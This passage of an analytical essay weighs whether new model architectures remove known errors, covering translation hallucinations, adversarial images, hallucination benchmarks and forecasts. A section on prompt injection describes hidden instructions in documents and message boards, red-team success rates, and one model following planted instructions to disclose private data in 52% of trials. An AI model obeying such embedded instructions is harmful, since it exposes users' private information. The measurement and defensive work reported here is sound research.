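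Agarwal and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the network's design. They suspected the part that writes the translation was unstable, so they replaced its recurrent units with a kind that can't behave chaotically. According to the blog post, hallucinations became more frequent. Adding altered copies of the training sentences worked best.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same error in six-layer transformers and traced much of it to the data. They trained ten networks on different random parts of a dataset, and counted a sentence as memorised if the networks trained on it translated it much better than the others did. Small changes to the input triggered hallucinations in 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but in only one of 100 sentences chosen at random. The gap was much smaller,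 8 against 4, under a measure that counted only translations that matched the reference exactly.

Raunak and colleagues then added wrong translations, which made up about 12% of the training data. The kind of mistake in the data affected the kind of hallucination, although the architecture stayed the same. When they paired a few source sentences with many unrelated translations, the transformer tended to repeat itself. When they paired many source sentences with a few unrelated translations, it wrote fluent sentences on other subjects, such as one about a football player.

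The training objective may also contribute. During training, a translation model always continues a correct translation, but in use it continues its own, which may already contain errors. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that scoring whole translations during training can improve results on unfamiliar text.

None of these remedies ended the problem, and Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) wrote that researchers had made very little progress in reducing it. However, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) notes that hallucinations are infrequent in translations of naturally occurring text, so the high rates above come from tests that make them likely.

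### Too little data

In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, the recurrent system did much worse than the phrase-based one on small datasets, which looked like clear evidence of a flaw in the architecture. With about 0.4 million words of training text, the recurrent system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one scored 16.4. The recurrent system took the lead at about 15 million words, and with 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4.

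*Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) showed that a recurrent system could do much better. Trained on only 100,000 words with settings similar to those of 2017, the system scored zero. Standard improvements, including a deeper recurrent network, raised the score to 7.2, and reducing the vocabulary from about 14,000 word pieces to 2,000 raised it to 12.1. Further tuning, especially hiding random words during training, brought it to 16.6, just above the phrase-based system's 15.9. An extra network component intended for small datasets brought no benefit once the other settings were tuned.

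Transformers also translated poorly at first when they had little training data. On a small Korean–English dataset, Sennrich and Zhang's recurrent system scored 10.4, while a transformer from earlier research had scored 6.0. *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that better settings greatly improved transformers too, with as few as 5,000 sentence pairs. If Koehn and Knowles had waited for a new architecture to solve this problem, they would have overlooked the easier solution of choosing better settings for the one they had.

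Language models can learn to translate from few sentence pairs, but this depends on how much of the language they have already learned from ordinary text. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached its best score for translating German, 41.6, after training on only 100,000 sentence pairs. A version with 13 billion parameters reached its best score, 43.6, after only 10,000. German made up 0.17% of Llama 2's original training text, and Hebrew less than 0.005%. Two multilingual models built on Llama 2 scored about 30 when translating into German, but only 0.7 and 2.5 when translating into Hebrew.

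Translation quality is now often limited by a shortage of ordinary text rather than of translations. A new problem is that too much training on translations can make a model translate worse. The larger Llama 2's translation score fell from 43.6 to 40.0 when its translation training data was increased from 10,000 sentence pairs to 10 million.

### Rare words and long sentences

Results on rare words were already mixed in 2017. Koehn and Knowles found that their recurrent system translated 60.1% of unseen words correctly, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. Splitting words into pieces helped, since a system could copy an unfamiliar surname piece by piece. Verbs and adjectives with many endings were harder. In one case, the recurrent system wrote that police "stabbed" a man when the original said they "closed in on" him.

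Neither later change clearly helped. In *Salute the Classic*, the dedicated transformer got 50.2% of unknown words right, the smaller Llama 2 got 48.8%, and the larger one got 42.3%. The test contained only 80 such words and differed from the one in 2017, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. *Salute the Classic* attributes the weakness to next-word training, which gives a model much more practice with common words.

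Long sentences are stronger evidence that a new architecture can reduce an error, but most of the improvement came before the transformer. Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into a fixed-size state and translated long sentences badly. Attention gave the network producing the translation access to every source word, which Koehn and Knowles say partly solved the problem. By 2017, recurrent systems with attention were better than phrase-based ones on sentences of up to about 60 word pieces, but beyond 80 pieces the recurrent systems' translations were about 14% too short.

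The transformer, which uses attention throughout, did not solve the rest of the problem. The dedicated transformer in *Salute the Classic* fell to a score of 0.4 on long documents, while Llama 2 scored 38.4 on documents of more than 500 words. Both learned to translate from single sentences. Llama 2 probably did better because it had already trained on long stretches of ordinary text, although its size may also have helped.

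### Attention and search

The last two weaknesses on the list are harder to trace across architectures. Koehn and Knowles checked whether attention was strongest on the source word that a standard alignment program matched to each word of the translation. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English, where attention was usually off by one position. The translations were still good. Attention in Llama 2 is even less useful for matching words, because almost every word the model writes attends most strongly to the same source word. This makes the network harder to interpret, but it isn't an error that a reader would notice.

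The search problem concerns the software that picks the translation. It keeps several partial translations as it goes and discards the least probable. Koehn and Knowles found that quality usually peaked when the software kept between 4 and about 30, and fell when it kept more, even though keeping more should help. The main reason was that the most probable translations were too short. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) relates this partly to noisy training data and to sentences having many correct translations.

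*Salute the Classic* kept only five partial translations at a time, so it doesn't show whether wider searches still cause problems. Language models often avoid the problem, without removing it, by choosing words at random according to their probabilities instead of searching.

Llama 2 is far behind current models, so its exact scores are out of date. But *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of translation with language models, still lists scarce data, ambiguous words and specialised terms as obstacles.

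### Images that fool a classifier

Computer vision went through a similar change a few years later. For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was a convolutional network, which passes small filters over a picture to detect local patterns. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

Convolutional networks were known to misclassify images after small changes, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Several early studies concluded that vision transformers were more robust to them, and papers such as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) examined the question in detail.

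*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) argued that many of these comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size, training data and training method. It therefore trained both kinds of network the same way. The two networks were DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar capacity, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). With the transformer's training methods, ResNet-50 resisted adversarial examples about as well as DeiT-S. Much of the transformer's apparent advantage had come from its training. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) notes that both kinds of network remained vulnerable.

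The transformer did keep an advantage on another test, which involved recognising unusual images, such as blurred photographs or pictures redrawn in a different style, even when both networks had the same training. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* attributes this advantage to attention. However, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that a convolutional network with several of the transformer's other design features, but without attention, was at least as robust as a vision transformer of similar size. Architecture does seem to matter here, but perhaps not because of attention, which people usually credit.

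### Commands in new combinations

A person who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the word "jump" can follow "jump twice" without further practice. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could do the same in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In their test, SCAN, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN.

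*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks scored 100% when the test commands were a random sample of all the commands, but only 12.5% when the test required them to combine familiar words systematically. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed the failure with new tests. It also mentions a possible cause that Lake and Baroni had found: the networks did not learn to represent a new verb similarly to the verbs they already knew.

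*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had improved without fully learning any of the rules that SCAN was meant to test.

Even a perfect score might not show that a network had this ability. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. A high score from a current language model would also be weak evidence about its architecture, because the model was trained on far more text than the networks of 2017, possibly including SCAN, which has been public for years.

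Lake and Baroni hoped that networks able to combine words systematically would greatly improve machine translation. Translation improved mostly because of transformers and far more text, not because of networks designed to be systematic.

### The tally

In this table, "removed" means only that an error stopped showing up in the kind of test that had revealed it, because these studies did not set a threshold for removal in advance.

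| Known error | Change of system | Outcome | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad translations of unfamiliar text | Recurrent networks to transformers to language models | Reduced | Mostly data; some help from architecture |
| Invented translations | The same | Reduced, on weak evidence | Unclear; cleaner and more varied data help |
| Need for many example translations | The same | Replaced by a need for ordinary text in each language | Tuning, then data and scale |
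| Errors on rare words | The same | Unchanged | None |
| Errors on long sentences | The same | Removed for documents of up to about 580 words | Attention, then probably training on long texts |
| Adversarial images | Convolutional networks to vision transformers | Unchanged when training is equal | Training explained the apparent gain |
| Errors on unusual images | The same | Reduced | Architecture, though perhaps not attention |
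| Failure on new combinations of commands | Recurrent to convolutional networks | Reduced | Architecture |

The table leaves out misplaced attention, which isn't an error in the translation, and wide searches, which *Salute the Classic* didn't test. Of the remaining eight errors, one disappeared, four became less common, two stayed about the same, and one was replaced by a new weakness. Architecture helped in several cases but didn't clearly remove any error by itself. The more recent change from plain to reasoning models mainly affected training and inference, so it isn't another example of a change in architecture.

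Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. Architecture alone removed the error in none of them, but even if the cases were independent, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true removal rate as high as 31%. The cases aren't independent, because five come from machine translation, and two of those overlap, since invented translations are a large part of what goes wrong on unfamiliar text. A forecaster who uses the tally as a conditional probability should give it limited weight.

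The choice of cases may also understate how much new architectures can fix. Koehn and Knowles listed what neural translators still did badly, so they left out the errors that neural translators had already reduced. Phrase-based systems, for example, often wrote clumsy or broken sentences. Müller and colleagues tested a phrase-based system and a transformer trained on the same medical documents. Only 2% of the phrase-based system's translations of the Koran were fluent, compared with 36% of the transformer's. Because the training data were the same, most of the improvement came from the new method. A list of phrase-based systems' errors, written a few years earlier, would have included more errors that the new architecture reduced.

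A tally of old errors leaves out any that nobody had seen before the change. Neural translators wrote more fluently than phrase-based systems, but they also invented translations far more often. Llama 2 handled long documents, but it took about 30 seconds per translation, while the dedicated transformer took 0.3 seconds. Counting only the old errors would overestimate how much each change helped.

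Attention was designed to help recurrent translators with long sentences, and it worked because it gave the network information that it had been losing. Byte-level models do something similar for spelling errors, which experiments have come closest to removing. When researchers only guessed at the cause of an error, as with the recurrent units meant to prevent hallucination, the new design didn't help or made things worse. A new architecture therefore has a better chance than the tally suggests if it supplies something that the old network demonstrably lacked, and probably no better chance if it was designed mainly for speed.

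## How error rates have moved in deployed models

Companies replace their language models every few months, usually without announcing a new architecture. If an error becomes less common over several generations while the architecture stays the same, reducing it did not require a new architecture. Outsiders can't apply this argument to the most widely used models because they don't know whether the architecture stayed the same.

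### The architectures in use

At the end of 2025, Raschka judged that the largest and most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, were still transformers that generate text from left to right. Many are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one, and a small router picks a few for each token. This reduces the computation a large network needs for each token, but it doesn't change how tokens exchange information.

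| Family | Difference from a standard transformer | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None, apart from refinements | Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks | DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 4, Kimi K2, gpt-oss, MiniMax-M2 |
| Hybrid | Recurrent or linear-attention layers replace most full attention | Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear, Granite 4.0, Nemotron Nano 2, Qwen3.8-27B |
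| Looped | The same layers run more than once | Nanbeige4.2-3B, Ouro |
| Diffusion | The model fills in many positions at once | LLaDA |

The looped models in the table are small. Nanbeige4.2-3B passes each token through its 22 layers twice, and its developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered data and reinforcement learning but doesn't name an architecture. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model card for that model is similarly brief, mentioning the usual kinds of data and training methods, and Google's own chips.

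Astra may not be a standard transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looping in part of the network. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised more details and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the looping. He thinks that Astra probably uses it, but that better data and training explain most of the model's success.

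Looping, which means repeating layers, would also be unlikely to explain better recall of facts. Raschka describes an experiment in *Beyond Parameters* (2025) in which repeating layers barely changed the amount of memorised information but improved results on multi-step mathematics. Doubling the depth would not remove the theoretical limit on networks of fixed depth.

Outsiders can see from closed models' error rates how far errors have fallen, but they can't tell whether architecture contributed to the change.

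### Invented facts

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. OpenAI released results for two of its smaller models alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues in September 2025. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many false answers even though it got slightly fewer questions right, so it must have improved by declining more often.

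*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test that lets researchers follow the same error across more models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, written using an automated system that drew on authoritative sources. Models answer without search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if confident. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

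If a model answers c of N questions correctly and i incorrectly, the two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

Hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, and declining to answer subtracts nothing. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

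The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is more useful to most readers, and it can be calculated from the published results. The table gives this share for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, using data from Jackson and colleagues, and for GPT-5.5, using the April 2026 edition of *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which is run by the company that created the test. The figures for Astra and Argon come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*.

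| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% |

The share of wrong answers from OpenAI's models fell from 49% to 19% in less than a year, but their hallucination rate didn't fall steadily. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was slightly more likely to guess when it lacked the answer, and only Astra reversed that increase. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54% instead of 51%, which would add only about one wrong answer per 100 questions.

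Argon makes far fewer mistakes than Astra, 12 fewer per 100 questions, but it also gives 12 fewer correct answers, so both models score about 44 on the index. If each wrong answer lost nine points, as it would under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 90% confidence target, Argon would do better, scoring about −15 to Astra's −107. A model that always declined to answer would score zero and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models might have declined more often if they had been told about the larger penalty.

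The best scores have also risen quickly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leading score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on a revised version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) argues that a best score of 54 still leaves models far from consistently reliable. That is true for difficult questions answered from memory, but much of the gap between 54 and 100 now comes from questions the model declines to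 answer rather than from false answers.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the September leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It must have declined, or only partially answered, nearly every question it didn't get right.

Error rates are much lower in ordinary conversation. According to AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong in a test on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The rate rose to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively, because a response contains many claims.

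OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated the reported error less often. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a search tool but made the tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the problem.

Anthropic's models also seem to often decline to answer when uncertain. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test and replied that it was unsure on 55.2%.

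These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that models hallucinate partly because most tests reward guessing. False answers fell most where models learned to decline to answer, which doesn't require a new architecture. The results can't rule out that Google or OpenAI changed the architecture, but they make it harder to argue that hallucination must stay near its 2025 level until someone replaces the transformer.

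### Letters and long texts

Letter counting is harder to follow across generations, perhaps because few testers are now interested in it. Artificial Analysis lists more than 30 benchmarks, and none tests spelling or letter counting. The best evidence from deployed models is still the contrast between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because R1 spells words out before counting.

The weakness remains when a model can't write out its working, as Qwen3.8-27B's CUTE score showed before the model was converted to bytes. Users of reasoning models may rarely see the mistake, but the network can still make it.

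Missed information in long texts is more closely tied to architecture, and one developer has reversed an architectural change because of errors. MiniMax, a Chinese company, built its June 2025 model, M1, with linear attention, an approximation that needs less compute because it doesn't score every pair of tokens. Its next model, M2, returned to full attention. According to Raschka, MiniMax said linear attention seemed to work well on ordinary prompts but was less accurate at reasoning and in conversations with many turns.

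The comparison between M1 and M2 isn't controlled, because M2 also has about half as many parameters and its training may have differed. Raschka also describes contrary evidence from Kimi Linear, a hybrid released around the same time. It did well on long-text and reasoning tests against an efficient form of full attention, while storing about 75% less information per token it had read. Keeping some full attention may explain the better result, but so may many other differences between the models.

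A change designed to save computation could also make this error more common. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a method that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of the model's reasoning but discards much of what came between. If the model needs an intermediate result from the discarded part, it must recompute the result or guess.

Long-text tests have also become more demanding. Older tests often required a model to find a single sentence hidden in a long document. Artificial Analysis now tests whether a model can combine information from documents of up to 100,000 tokens, and another of its tests uses long, fragmented medical records. A model with a perfect score on the older tests could still return an outdated drug dose from such records.

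### Instructions hidden in documents

Some security specialists believe prompt injection will survive any improvement to current models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

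David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that language models do not separate instructions from data, so prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do, for example by withholding sensitive tools from a model that reads emails from strangers.

Since then, the measured rates have fallen sharply. In OpenAI's automated tests of malicious instructions in web pages and other outside content, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist 3.77% of attacks and Astra failed to resist 0.21%, a reduction by a factor of about 18. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker.

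OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task in which they could find a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would misbehave this way in normal use.

An outside company, Gray Swan, ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks on models that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

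These results are consistent with David C's expectation that developers could reduce the risk but not remove it. A failure rate of 0.21% would be excellent for most kinds of error, but attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

His argument also applies only to models that don't mark which text is data. *ASIDE*, which rotates the vectors of data tokens, shows that an architecture can mark it, although this hasn't stopped all attacks either. So far, training has brought a larger measured improvement in deployed models than new architectures have, but prompt injection remains one of the errors where a new architecture could most clearly help.

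### New puzzles and the software around the model

The fastest improvement has come on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's family of puzzles for testing whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The low score in 2025 didn't prove that language models couldn't solve such puzzles.

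The improvement on ARC-AGI-2 didn't fully carry over to ARC-AGI-3, in which the system plays simple games without being told the rules or the goal. Both benchmarks test models on unfamiliar problems, but according to Raschka, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 despite its high score on ARC-AGI-2.

Astra then did much better, but its score depended heavily on the harness, the part of the scaffold that connects the model to the games. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a new one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* observes that a score that changes this much measures the whole system, not the model alone.

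Changing the harness, the software around the model, raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, from 62.7% to 99.9%. That is more than most of the architectural changes in the controlled experiments did. Someone comparing two models with different harnesses could easily credit the network with an improvement that came from the software. Raschka contrasts Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Sol probably didn't use the new harness, so Astra's 62.7% is the fairer comparison.

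The improvement between the two models is still large. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra a "meaningful step change". But without knowing Astra's architecture, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from looping, more training, better data or something else.

### Errors that come from learning to predict text

Another way to find the cause of an error is to predict it from how the model learned. McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which describes the problem a language model has to solve in terms of its training task, training data and architecture. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

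"Embers of Autoregression" tested language models on simple ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding such a cipher takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was unlikely. Models also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with shifts that are just as easy but rarer.

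In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Training it to reason had reduced the bias, but o1 was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was a likely piece of text.

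If the bias comes from the training task and data, a new architecture that learns to predict the same text should have much of the same bias. These studies didn't compare architectures, so they don't prove this. They show that knowing the training objective is enough to predict some errors, and that further training can reduce them.

Errors don't always fall steadily as models improve. In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They awarded prizes for 11 tasks, including MemoTrap, which asks models to end well-known proverbs with unfamiliar words. Larger models had memorised the usual endings more firmly, so they were more likely to ignore the instruction and write those instead.

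Some of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested larger models on the 11 tasks, including PaLM, a transformer with 540 billion parameters. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose in the largest ones. It kept falling on four others. They suggested that each task contains an easier task that can distract a model. Medium-sized models can do the easier task, but only the largest can ignore it and do the right one.

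Extending the original trend would therefore have given the wrong forecast for six of the 11 tasks, and the reversal did not require a new architecture. The four remaining tasks are a reason not to assume that more scale will fix every error.

### How a falling average can mislead

Models may do better on a test because they have already seen the questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, and on average models scored 0.2 points higher on the private questions. Memorising the public questions therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

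The check can't show whether developers have trained their models on similar questions, which would improve both scores. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that two people suspected Google of tuning Argon to do well on benchmarks at the expense of the product. Their suspicion isn't strong evidence, but such tuning would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Developers and testers also change the tests. OpenAI dropped two older measures of prompt injection because recent models had reached the top of the scale. Anthropic made its test of questions with false premises harder, so Claude Mythos Preview's honesty score of 80% isn't comparable with older results. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the first version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the second, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' overall scores. Plotting both figures on one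 graph would make Argon appear to improve dramatically within about a month.

The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. Jackson and colleagues used existing models' answers to make sure that their questions were difficult, so those models scored low partly by design. Later models may have scored higher partly because the questions had not been selected to be difficult for them. The same problem affects OpenAI's test on conversations in which users had reported errors. A new model would probably make fewer mistakes in those conversations even if it were no more accurate overall, because it would make its mistakes elsewhere.

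Even a real fall in the average error rate can hide a kind of error that has hardly changed. In an invented example, 95% of questions are easy and 5% are about obscure facts. An old model gets 10% of the easy questions and 80% of the obscure ones wrong, for an average error rate of 13.5%. A new model gets 1% and 76% wrong. The average falls to about 4.8%, but the new model is nearly as unreliable as the old one on obscure facts.

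About 1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong in ordinary conversations, but it answered about half of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrongly. The two tests count errors differently, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. If the threshold for removing hallucination were one wrong claim in 100, GPT-5.2 would already have met it in OpenAI's conversation test. Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised AA-Omniscience, would miss a threshold of one wrong answer in 100 questions there. The highest accuracy on that test is 68%, so Argon fails to answer at least 32% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 4% is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly, which comes to more than 1% of all questions.

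## What experts, markets and past predictions say

Forecasters also use the opinions of people who study or build language models. Surveys, bets and interviews record many of these opinions, but few address whether a new architecture would remove a particular error. Most concern either the transformer's future popularity or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

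### What researchers said in a survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students.

In the most widely quoted result, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

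The survey question was broader than LeCun's claim. Someone could give the same answer because they think the transformer is a good architecture with a bad training method, or because they think intelligence requires a body. Neither view implies that a new architecture would stop a model from making up facts such as birthdays. The second view isn't rare, since 75% of those who answered the survey's questions on robots and other embodied systems agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

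The questions about factuality are more relevant. Respondents rated the importance of research on six ways to make models more factual: fact-checking tools, reinforcement learning, better data quality, data curation, synthetic training data and new neural network architectures. New architectures ranked first, with 73% rating them important or very important, followed by fact-checking tools at 70%. The order means little, because the difference is only about 14 people if everyone answered.

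The ratings also reflect which research people think is worth doing, rather than how likely it is to succeed. A researcher might want more work on new architectures because they look promising or because too few people are trying them. The same report's chapter on factuality describes fine-tuning, search, fact-checking software, step-by-step prompting and better data, none of which requires a new architecture.

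About 60% of respondents disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The published summary gives no date for "soon" and no error rate for "solved". The chapter defines a factual system as one that doesn't output false statements, but supports its claim that the problem is far from solved by citing the share of SimpleQA questions that the best models answered correctly, which was less than half in December 2024. A model with that score could still meet the definition if it declined to answer the other questions. Work on the report ended in spring 2025, so respondents had seen at most the first reasoning models, and not the later fall in false answers.

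Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, where AAAI warns of bias. Press reports tend to leave this out. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most members think human-level intelligence will need a lot of symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. The claim probably comes from the 61.8% who thought symbolic techniques should make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. If that percentage covers only those who answered the reasoning questions, it represents about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research.

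Adding symbolic AI doesn't have to change the architecture either. The AAAI report mentions an Amazon service that checks a model's answers against a set of rules and discards any that break the rules. This adds to the scaffold but leaves the network unchanged.

### A bet on the transformer

Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, have a bet that ends on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that simulates the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks that day, and otherwise Rush wins. The code for the bet's web page, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from March 2022.

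Rush explained his side in an interview with Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*). He had become interested in S4, a state-space model, and wanted to believe that a lab with a small budget could still come up with something radically new. He had also given a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He concluded that the core had barely changed, and wondered whether that would still be true five years later.

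Even so, he expected to lose. Developers plan very large models years ahead, so they avoid risky changes. If chip makers then design hardware around the transformer, rival architectures become even harder to try. Potts thought Rush would win.

Rush didn't think the transformer's success proved much about its quality. He said it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest on today's chips were also the smartest. Potts suggested it might not be a coincidence, since doing many simple operations in parallel and combining the results flexibly could be a good way to compute. Rush found this interesting but couldn't see how to test it. If the transformer succeeded mainly because it suits today's chips, an architecture that makes fewer errors could exist for years without any large company adopting it.

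Traders on Manifold, who use play money, gave Frankle's side a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The market is small, with 129 traders by April. Between those dates, the total traded rose from about 23,000 to about 25,000 units of play money. A new user starts with 1,000, so a few newcomers could have caused the 8-point rise.

Metaculus forecasters gave much higher odds in answer to *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which asks almost the same thing. In October 2024, 13 forecasters put the chance at 72%. The forecast rose to 90% with 16 forecasters and reached 98% with 19 in late 2025. Timing doesn't explain the gap with Manifold, whose price was below 65% both before and after that.

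Different views of what counts as a transformer could explain it. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people agree there is a 60% chance that standard transformers will lead in January 2027 and a 40% chance that hybrids will. If one of them is 95% sure that a hybrid counts as a transformer, that person should put Frankle's chance of winning at 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95, or 98%. The other, who sees only a 10% chance that a hybrid counts, should put it at 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 64%.

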